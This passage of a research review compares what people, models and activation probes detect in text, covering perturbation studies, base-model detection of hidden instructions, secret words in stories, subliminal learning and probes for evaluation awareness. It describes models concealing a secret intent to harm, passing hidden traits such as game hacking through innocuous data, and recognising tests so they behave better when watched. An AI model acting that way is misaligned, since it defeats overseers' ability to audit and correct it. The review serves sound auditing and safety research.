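of the time. Taking a majority vote of three students would lower this, but probably only to a little over a quarter. The models had no such problem, because the same model read both versions, although its answers still varied somewhat at random.

Disagreement between students lowers their mutual information, so it makes them look less stable than they were. On the gender and style edits, where students were found to be more stable, this disagreement shrinks their measured lead and the entropy cap enlarges it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The dataset records each student's answers, so a researcher could measure how often students disagreed about the same version and subtract that from the disagreement between versions.

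For the format changes, disagreement between students inflates the number of changed recommendations and could explain much of the 20-point difference between the students and the models. But random disagreement would push answers both ways, and the students' overall rates moved far in one direction, so the students did respond to the summaries.

But the summaries had lost information. One original case described a 45-year-old man with a rash and gave physical examination findings. Its summary left out his age and sex, and presented what remained of the examination as the patient's own account. Each summary contained only what the simulated patient had said, so anything the simulated doctor didn't ask about could disappear. Part of the students' response was probably a sensible reaction to missing evidence, and that part belongs to the meaning term.

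The models may have failed to notice that evidence was missing, or they may have recommended tests for nearly everyone regardless. Gourabathina and colleagues also suggest that models may understand model-written text better than people do. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### Small edits that change the meaning

Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies, sometimes changing only one letter. One edit turned an elderly neighbor into an elderly mosquito. They predicted that people would respond more to the changes than models would, because they think models generalize from similar wording instead of similar meaning. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

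Four models rated both sets ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

| Reader | Average change in rating | Correlation between its own ratings of the two sets | Correlation with people, original set | Correlation with people, reworded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
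| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings more than GPT-4o-mini's in 28 of 30 cases. People rated campaigning for the release of "wrongfully convicted prisoners" 2.60 on average, but −1.35 when the prisoners were "rightfully convicted". GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions 3.86 and 3.81. In another scenario, someone who found an expensive briefcase tried to locate its owner. When "owner" was changed to "key", people's average rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47, while the model's rose slightly. The model did respond to some edits, such as a change from copying a classmate's exam answers to copying a classmate's notes.

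This human evidence is stronger than the evidence from the medical students because around 190 people rated each version. Their individual differences mostly average out, so a typical average is uncertain by only about 0.15 points. The models' ratings also had plenty of room to fall. A rating of 3.86 is near the top of the scale, so a reader who noticed "rightfully" could have lowered it by almost 8 points.

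The experiment included no paraphrases that kept the meaning the same, so it doesn't measure how much wording alone changes people's or models' answers. This doesn't weaken the main result, because subtracting that baseline would only make the models' small response smaller. A better objection is that the models' prompts included example scenarios with ratings, which may have drawn the models toward conventional answers.

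The results for Llama and Centaur are also less clear. Their ratings of the two sets correlated more strongly than people's did, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate regression, both models did respond to the edits differently from people. All four models are much less capable than current ones, which may be more sensitive to these edits.

### Other experiments with people and models

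In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. They then rewrote dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. According to PsyPost, people's answers stayed relatively stable, while the models kept favouring inaction and the answer "no".

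The researchers also adapted posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. One version of each question asked about doing something, and the other asked about not doing it. 404 Media reports that people's answers showed an average yes–no difference of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for four models.

A model could show this bias because it reads the two questions differently, or because it prefers one answer word. Huang separated the possible causes by independently varying the question, the order of the options and the labels, but did not test new human participants. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for the rest.

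GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had an apparent bias of only −0.08. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, a preference that an ordinary pair of opposite questions would not have revealed.

People and models can also respond similarly. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, made the same changes to the instructions given to people and models for classifying texts. Changing the set of labels or their format affected both. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than they affected models.

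Some texts are harder to classify consistently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models were generally more likely to give a text different labels across prompts when human coders also disagreed about it, although this varied by model. A model will therefore tend to look sensitive to wording on a test with many ambiguous texts, and people might too.

### What a two-sided test needs

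The experimenter should give people and models the same texts, questions and answer options, and should measure both readers against the same baseline. Let D(E) be how much a reader's answers change after the edit under test, and D(P) how much they change after a harmless paraphrase of the same size. The difference in sensitivity to the edit itself is

G = [D_model(E) − D_model(P)] − [D_people(E) − D_people(P)]

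Suppose a gender swap changes 15% of a model's answers and 9% of people's, while a matched paraphrase changes 14% and 4%. The gender swap then adds 1 percentage point to the model's changes and 5 points to people's, so G is −4 points. Comparing only the 15% and the 9% would make the model look more sensitive to gender than people are. To compare sensitivity to harmless wording instead, the experimenter would use repeated readings of an identical text as the baseline.

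Repeated readings are harder to get from people than from a model, because someone who rereads a case may remember their earlier answer, which makes people look more stable than they are. Using separate groups avoids this but adds disagreement between people. A reasonable compromise is to show each person one version of every case and rotate the versions among people. The experimenter can also give some cases to a second group unchanged, to measure how much answers differ without any edit.

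Pooling people's answers can also hide the effect of rewording. If half the participants switch from "yes" to "no" and the other half do the reverse, the overall distribution stays the same even though every answer changed. In general, the JSD between pooled answers can't exceed the average JSD for the individuals. Comparing a crowd with a single model therefore tends to make people look steadier than they are. It is fairer to compare individuals with individual models, or a crowd with a pool of models.

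The cases should not be obvious to either people or models, which the experimenter can check in a pilot. Ratings or probabilities are better than yes-or-no answers, which hide smaller shifts. The answer format also needs to vary. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments. They argue that effects like this undermine earlier conclusions about those judgments.

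Readers can also answer in their own words. Huang had models do this and used other models to classify their decisions. Two families of classifier agreed 99.3% of the time, and the resulting positions correlated well with the models' numerical ratings (median 0.87). People could answer the same way, provided the classifiers aren't told whether a person or a model wrote each answer.

Finally, the test should include edits that change the meaning, to catch a reader who ignores the text.

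### When people and models respond to different features

If rewording a text changes a model's answers but not people's, an overseer can't rely on human reviewers to predict how the model will respond to an instruction and has to test the wording on the model. People and models may still differ in how they use the information in a text rather than in what they can extract from it, since the medical students could see every exclamation mark and every "maybe".

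If people's answers change and the model's don't, the model is a poor substitute for people in checking the text. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether automatic summaries preserve what clinicians need. If it tested them with the models in the MedPerturb study, it would see similar overall recommendations for the original cases and the summaries, and might approve the summaries despite a problem that the students' recommendations would have shown.

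Agreement on ordinary examples is also weak evidence that people and models are using the same features of a text. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.99, yet it rated freeing the guilty about as highly as freeing the innocent. An overseer who writes a rule should therefore test it on pairs of cases that share most of their words but require different decisions. If the model treats both cases alike, its earlier agreement with people may have depended on words that happened to accompany the feature the rule is about.

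## Traces in text that models detect and people miss

A text can also contain information about its source. Suppose source A and source B are equally likely to have written it. If a reader can identify the source more than half the time, the text contains some of this information. The sources might be two models, one model under two different instructions, or a real user and a safety tester, a case the next section covers. The average amount of information a text contains about its source is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between A's texts and B's texts, which is at most 1 bit. A given reader may get only a small part of it.

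### The best test of who wrote a text

The log-likelihood ratio compares how probable a text x is under each source:

Λ(x) = log₂ P(x|A) − log₂ P(x|B)

If a text is four times as probable under A as under B, Λ is 2 bits, and a reader who started at even odds should now give A a probability of 0.8. Λ measures the strength of the evidence, so it has no upper limit. At 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, but the reader has still settled only one two-way question, which carries 1 bit of information.

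The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no test beats this ratio when the tester knows both sources exactly. A test is a list of texts that the tester will attribute to A. Each text on the list adds P(x|A) to the share of A's texts that the test catches, and P(x|B) to the share of B's texts that it wrongly attributes to A. For a fixed limit on these wrong attributions, the best list therefore starts with the texts that have the highest ratio.

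Evidence from independent texts adds up, because their probabilities multiply and logarithms turn products into sums. Over k texts, the average total grows in proportion to k, while the random spread grows only in proportion to √k. A common measure of how well scores separate two sources is AUC, the chance that a random text from A scores above a random text from B, where 0.5 is guessing. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, then

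AUC for k texts = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one text))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

### Reading hidden instructions with a base model

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used this ratio to look for hidden instructions in the output of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Olmo comes as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and as a chat model, which its developers trained further to act as an assistant. The procedure was:

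1. Give the chat model a hidden instruction, such as to love owls, and have it write lists of numbers or short answers to everyday ethical questions.
2. Remove any answer that gives the instruction away.
3. Have the base model calculate how probable each text is after a description of an assistant that loves owls, and again after a description of one that loves trains.
4. Add up the log-likelihood ratios for 30 texts.

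For comparison, Amram showed each text to two chat models along with both candidate instructions and asked which one had produced it. Amram then added up the scores from their answers over 30 texts in the same way. The AUCs were:

| Sources | Texts | Olmo base model | Olmo chat model, asked directly | GPT-4.1, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
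| Owls or eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no instruction | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Secret harm or no instruction | Answers | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The "secret harm" instruction gave the model a secret desire to harm the user, but added that there was no opportunity here, so it should act helpful and honest. When Amram offered this model easy opportunities to do harm, 5.8% of its replies were harmful, the same rate as with no instruction. The instruction left a trace in the text but no misbehaviour for a reader to catch.

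That trace is faint in any one text. On a single list of numbers, the base model's AUC for owls or trains was 0.62. If each list adds independent evidence, the AUC for n lists should be about Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(0.62)), which gives 0.83 for ten lists and 0.95 for 30. Amram found 0.84 and 0.96. The high figures for 30 texts are therefore about what weak, independent evidence would add up to.

Under the same assumptions, an AUC of 0.62 corresponds to about 0.03 bits, and 30 lists together give about 0.60 bits. Amram's data match the estimate for 30 lists. With scores rescaled on a separate set of questions, the average code length for the right answer was 0.276 nats, compared with 0.693 nats for a reader who knows nothing. The difference is 0.417 nats, or 0.60 bits.

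The rescaling matters because the raw scores overstate the evidence. For secret harm, a raw score of 1 nat was worth only about 0.2 nats, and a reader who used the raw totals without rescaling them would have had a code length of 2.1 nats, three times that of a reader who ignored the texts. An auditor can work out the correction by having the audited model write samples under each candidate instruction. Corrections from a different model or a different pair of instructions didn't work.

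The base model also gets only a small part of the available information. The chat model that wrote the answers can score them given the real instructions, which yields nearly the true ratio. Its AUC on a single secret-harm answer was 0.97, which corresponds to roughly 0.7 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for the base model. Yet when Amram asked the same chat model directly which instruction had produced the answers, it couldn't tell even from 30 of them, although its probabilities contain that information.

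An AUC far below 0.5 also shows that a reader has detected something. When Amram shuffled the labels, AUCs for 30 texts mostly fell between about 0.35 and 0.65. The chat model's 0.36 on secret harm could therefore be chance, but its 0.02 on owls or no instruction could not. The chat model separated those lists almost perfectly but attributed them to the wrong sources, so it extracted more from them than the base model did. Amram didn't reverse the answers, because an auditor without labelled examples wouldn't know to do so. That is fair for comparing practical tools, but it understates what the chat model can detect.

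### What the base model was responding to

Amram ran several checks on whether the scores reflect the particular instruction. With descriptions of animal lovers, the base model could barely distinguish the secret-harm instruction from no instruction, as hoped. But a description of an assistant with an unspecified "hidden intention" also picked out the owl lover, even though it had no hidden intention. Vague descriptions therefore seem to detect any instruction.

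Some of the signal in ordinary prose probably comes from visible style. The owl-loving model used the first person in 56% of its answers, compared with 4% without the instruction. When Amram also told the models not to mention their animals, the base model could no longer distinguish owls from eagles in prose (AUC 0.56), though it still did somewhat better than chance on numbers (0.70). The results also depended on the wording of the instruction. Two milder versions reduced the AUC for owls or trains from 0.96 to between 0.59 and 0.77.

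A base model from another developer could detect much of the same signal. Qwen2.5's base model reached 0.82 on Olmo's secret-harm answers, while Qwen's chat model reached only 0.61 even when given the exact instructions. An auditor therefore doesn't necessarily need the model that wrote the texts, but does need a list of suspected instructions. Given 30 answers and six candidate instructions, the base model picked the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

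Amram didn't test any human readers, but read many of the answers and found it very hard to see any secret intention in them. In one pair, a student asks about a group member who isn't contributing. The secret-harm answer suggests talking to that person privately, and the secret-friendship answer suggests raising it politely with the team. Either could come from an ordinary assistant. This makes a large gap between people and the base model plausible, but one person's impression isn't enough to measure it in bits. For a like-for-like comparison, the person would also have to judge each of 30 answers and add up the judgments, because the base model's score is a total over 30 answers.

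### Secret words that shape stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, usually the same model, then saw two stories with different secrets and had to choose which one went with a given word, a two-alternative forced choice in which guessing gives 50%. None of the stories contained its secret word, but Llama 4 still chose correctly 79.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78.1% and DeepSeek V3.2 77.6%.

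If a reader is right with probability a on a question with two equally likely answers, its choices carry at least

1 − H(a) = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits per question. An accuracy of 79% gives 0.26 bits.

The formula gives the same result for a and 1 − a. In another condition, Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. GPT-5.4 then matched the words to its own stories only 8.8% of the time, which carries 0.57 bits, more than twice the information carried by Llama's 79%. For example, when Claude Opus was hiding the word "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over 90, so a reader looking for patience will pick the other story.

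Holtzman and West also tried warning the reader to look for conspicuous absences. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 42.9%, but its choices now carried less than 0.02 bits of information about the answer. The warning had corrected only some of its errors, so reversing its choices no longer revealed the answer.

Averaging over words can hide information in the same way. Under the ordinary instruction not to reveal the word, GPT-5.4 was right 41.9% of the time, which corresponds to 0.02 bits, but it was right every time for "entropy" and wrong every time for "bracket". With only one story per word, chance may explain much of that contrast. The main results are also less precise than 420 independent trials would be, because each model's 420 comparisons reuse the same 15 stories. The effect did appear with 15 other nouns chosen at random, for which the Llama, DeepSeek and two Claude models scored between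 60% and 70%.

The number of bits again depends on the reader. Claude Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 86.7% of the time (0.43 bits), compared with 77.6% (0.23 bits) for DeepSeek itself. The number also depends on how much freedom the writer has. For short jokes, accuracy was close to 50%, partly because Claude Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

All the readers in these tests were models. Holtzman and West say they can informally pick out stories with secrets, but leave a proper test with human readers to future work. The gap between people and models may well be small here. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a character who tightened the strings and drew a bow across them. Anyone who knew to look for a violin would find it. Traces like this are in the story's meaning, and people who miss them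 may not know there is a secret.

Other traces appear only across many texts. When told to hide its secret word, Claude Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. But the story whose word was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. A person reading only that story would notice nothing odd.

### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Amram's number lists come from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard anything except numbers and train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists. The student never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal it often says "cat".

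The effect can be very strong or absent, depending on how the student model learns. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student that could change all its weights freely named cats 3% of the time, while one restricted to the smallest possible LoRA adapter, a low-rank addition to the model's weights, named them 87% of the time.

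Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) now seem to have gone too far in concluding from a similar pattern, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect is a quirk of this training method. Feng and colleagues got the same increase by restricting a student's changes in other ways, and by giving it more distinct lists. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model without any adapter. But Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile. One of their students named wolves 98% of the time when tested with the same system prompt (standing instructions) it was trained with, and 13% with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

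### Where the signal is

The teacher's trait must change the numbers it writes, or the student would have nothing to learn from. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes earlier work that traced most of the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare points where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. When experimenters excluded those tokens from training, students mostly stopped picking up the trait.

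A student model that learns to reproduce a teacher's choice of numbers also seems to learn the internal state behind it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling the teacher to love cats shifts its activations in a fairly consistent direction, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift removed over half of the trait. Numbers can pass on a taste for cats because a shift towards cats also changes which numbers the model prefers, and the student can match those preferences by making the same shift.

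Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning, as it would if a cat lover wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share, which should weaken meaningful associations and strengthen accidental ones. With the noise, the student's preference shifted 1.9 times as much in one model and 1.3 times as much in another. This is good evidence that accidental links carry much of the signal, and knowing a lot about cats would not help a person find it.

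Blank and colleagues describe a shift in students whose teachers had received a written instruction, but Hadley and Gultepe didn't find it. The results may be compatible, because the two teams used different models and defined the direction differently. Blank and colleagues measured what the instruction did to the teacher, while Hadley and Gultepe measured the model's response to a request to talk about the animal.

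If the links are accidental, a model with different weights shouldn't share them. Transfer is strongest between copies of the same model, but Tang and colleagues also found some transfer, though weaker, between small models with different starting weights, training data and designs. To test how simple the signal might be, they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. At least in Pythia, a simple count of the numbers contains much of a signal that nobody would notice by reading the lists.

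Subliminal learning usually takes thousands of examples because each number a teacher writes is a single random draw from its probabilities, so it reveals little about them. Amram needed 30 texts for the same reason. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave students either the teacher's numbers or its full probabilities for every possible next token. A few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's internal shift almost exactly from the probabilities, while tens of thousands still fell well short of that with the numbers alone.

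The amount of information that data carries about a teacher's trait doesn't necessarily predict what a student will learn. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) calculated the mutual information between a teacher's trait and its use of ten numbers that they had linked to each possible answer. The correlation between this mutual information and the change in the student ranged from −0.13 to 0.44 across 12 settings. A measure based on the teacher's activations correlated more strongly with the change, at 0.35 to 0.81. Ten numbers are a coarse summary of the data, so a fuller count might have predicted more.

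Amram also found traces that a model could detect without a matching change in behavior. Students trained on the owl lover's numbers named owls at most 2% of the time, and students trained on the secret-harm answers were no more harmful than others. Yet the base model could distinguish the secret-harm students' answers from ordinary students' answers, with an AUC of 0.94 for 30 answers.

Hadley and Gultepe call the patterns in the numbers invisible to human inspection. That is very plausible, but in the failed attempts they cite, Cloud and colleagues used models to search the data. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher writes ordinary answers and filters remove every reference to its preference. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces in this data that people and models can often identify. "Unrelated" data may therefore contain signals a careful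 reader would catch.

### How well people detect concealment

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about a topic, either by instructing them or by training them further, then had them write stories on unrelated prompts. Ten computer science graduate students studied labelled examples from a Llama model that was hiding its knowledge of athletes, and judged ten new texts for each method of concealment. The researchers also trained a small language model to classify such texts.

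| Method of concealment | Students | Trained classifier | Gap (bits per text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 64% (0.06 bits) | 63% (0.05 bits) | −0.01 |
| Further training | 70% (0.12 bits) | 98% (0.86 bits) | 0.74 |

The gap, measured here as the classifier's bits minus the students', is large for concealment by training and practically zero for concealment by instruction. The researchers' conclusion that classifiers detect concealment more reliably than people therefore holds only for concealment by training. The comparison is loose because the classifier's figures cover several models and topics, while the students judged texts from one model on one topic. The students' 64% accuracy is also imprecise because it rests on only 100 judgments, ten from each of ten students. Their true accuracy could easily be between 54% and 73%, and the range is wider if they all judged the same ten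 texts.

Ashok and colleagues stress that the students rarely agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa was 0.03 for instruction and 0.22 for training. But if readers are each right with probability a and make independent errors, kappa should be about (2a − 1)², which is 0.08 at 64% accuracy and 0.16 at 70%. The low agreement is therefore roughly what weak readers would produce, and it adds little to the accuracy figures.

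Further training had made the models less fluent and more repetitive, which probably helped both kinds of reader. Models instructed to conceal left subtler traces, and the classifiers missed them entirely in larger models, giving every text from Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same label. This method of training classifiers failed on those models, but another reader might still find something. Holtzman and West found that secret words became easier to detect as models got larger, but their readers knew which word to look for, while the classifiers had to learn what concealment looks like.

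### Checking data and outputs by eye

People usually check a dataset by reading a sample and looking for anything suspicious. This works poorly when the evidence amounts to 0.03 bits per text, even for a reader who can detect it, because no single text will look suspicious. It is better to record a judgment on every text and add them up. If errors were independent, someone who is right about 64% of individual texts, as the students were, would be right about a source 94% of the time by taking a majority vote over 30 of its texts. Nobody seems to have tested people this way. If people do no better than chance on each text, as may be true of the number lists, adding up judgments won't help, though counting how often each number appears might.

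Removing suspicious words from training data does not always stop a model from learning a hidden preference. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's probabilities after excluding the name of a company that the teacher favoured. A person searching the training targets for the name would have found nothing, but the students' average probability for it still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40, because the probabilities of related words carried the preference.

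Overseers can also test the trained model, although a narrow test can miss a trait. Zhao and Zhong found that another trait increased more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Feng and colleagues found students that gave "Qwen", their own model's name, as their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Tests should therefore cover related traits and ordinary requests, using the system prompts that the model saw in training. Students can also pick up more serious traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a game tried to hack the game in 58% of episodes.

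A base model can score large numbers of outputs or training texts against specific suspicions, such as a hidden loyalty to one company. It can rank the texts without labelled examples, but it needs them to turn the scores into reliable probabilities. It will also miss anything that nobody thought to describe. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) partly addresses this by using the data itself to search for a description of the teacher model's trait.

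Some kinds of training involve no suspicious text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes student models that trained only on their own writing, while a judge model with a hidden preference scored each piece. The students picked up the preference through the scores. An overseer who read all the training text would see only the students' writing, so they would also need a record of which model did the scoring and what instructions it had.

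## Probes of internal activations compared with what people and models report

When Amram asked a chat model which hidden instruction had produced a set of answers, the model couldn't tell, although its own probabilities contained the information. Asking a model about a text can therefore miss much of what the model could extract from it. Researchers with access to the model's internals can instead look at its activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes the text.

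### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from these activations. To find out whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher would:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. This gives a long list of numbers for each statement.
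3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the numbers, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the probe on statements it hasn't seen, and report its accuracy or AUC.

Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (*Conditional probing*, 2021) show that a probe's score estimates usable information. The class of readers V is the set of linear classifiers, and training searches for the best one. The probe's average code length on new texts estimates H_V(Y|h), where h is the activations and Y is the label. Subtracting H_V(Y|h) from H_V(Y) gives the usable information, I_V(h→Y).

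Like decryption, the model's processing can't add Shannon information about the label, but it can make the label much easier to predict. A high probe score means that the model has already done most of the computation needed to extract the property.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may store the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes this point in general terms. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, while a classifier that knew only who had placed each disc, and ignored the rule that discs change colour, reached 80%. But when researchers changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine"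 and "theirs", a linear probe reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

### Correcting the score

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Control tasks test for this. In one, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these tags from language, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

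Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how much effort the probe needs as well as how well it does. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train a probe on those labels and use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

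L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1 | activations)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap and the total is small.

Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 950,000 words and 45 possible tags. Dividing their totals by the number of words gives the code lengths below:

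| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits per word, real tags | Bits per word, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 0.12 | 0.77 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the model would appear to have learned the random tags better. But the real tags had shorter code lengths at every layer. At layer 1, the code for the random tags was five times as long as the code for the real ones, although accuracy differed by less than six percentage points.

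Neither correction removes information that was obvious before the model processed the text. "The" is an article in every sentence, so a probe can get its part of speech from the word alone. Subtracting the score of a baseline probe, trained only on the word, doesn't quite solve the problem. Suppose the activations contained only what the word leaves open, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on these activations would score below the baseline even though the activations add information.

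Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One gets B alone and the other gets B and the activations:

I_V(h→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,h)

Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second, so information seemed to fade between the layers. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the drop measured by subtraction was information that the word itself supplies.

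Garg uses the wording of the whole text as the baseline, and asks how much of the remaining distance to the best possible score the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe − baseline) / (best possible − baseline)

A probe's high accuracy is weak support for published claims that a model represents truth if wording alone predicts which statements are true. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier that saw only short sequences of characters and words was right 97–99% of the time, leaving almost nothing for a probe to add. A harder test trained both the classifier and the probes on the number comparisons, then had them judge Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier fell to 49%, no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. This second result is much better evidence that the model represents truth separately from wording.

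### Decodable information that a model doesn't use

A probe measures what information can be extracted from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. For example, a probe could easily detect whether a request uses British or American spelling if the activations encode it, even if the spelling never affects the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

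One way to test whether a model uses a property that a probe detects is to remove the direction the probe relies on from the model's activations. If the behaviour stays the same, the model probably wasn't using that information, although it may have a second copy elsewhere. Another way is to run the model on two texts that differ in the property and copy the relevant part of the activations from one run into the other. If the model uses the property, its output should change to match the copied value.

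Steering, a cruder method, adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model relies on it at normal strength, because many directions will change what a model writes if the multiple is large enough.

### Is this text a test?

A safety test is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Researchers have tested whether people, models and probes can distinguish text that comes from a test from text that comes from real use. This is one of the few questions with results for all three.

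In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. People did better than the models overall, so the information gap (the model's bits minus the person's) was negative on this question.

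Li and colleagues updated the test with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the interaction was meant to get something done or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the scores followed normal curves, these AUCs would correspond to about 0.16 and 0.40 bits out of a possible 1. The conversion is rough because five yes-or-no answers can produce only six scores.

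Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. This doesn't show that models have overtaken people, because Li and colleagues tested no human readers and used different transcripts than Needham did. Nobody seems to have published a newer human comparison.

The results also depend on how the test was built:

- Every model found transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model had written a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in its scores, so a careless choice of transcripts can partly measure whether the reader recognises a style.
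- A fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model.
- On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but usually did when asked about its origin. The two questions differ in meaning, since a benchmark can contain perfectly practical tasks.

Asking about tests may also make a model more suspicious. Raising every score equally wouldn't affect the AUC, but some scores may rise more than others. A model could also lie about what it recognises, a possibility Li and colleagues say nobody has ruled out.

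Probes avoid both problems because they don't ask the model anything. An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), trained linear probes on sets of contrasting prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from just 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences in activations to get a direction, then scored each new text by how far its activations lay along it. They used these scores to try to separate real conversations from prompts in an honesty test. In all six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer had an AUC above 0.7.

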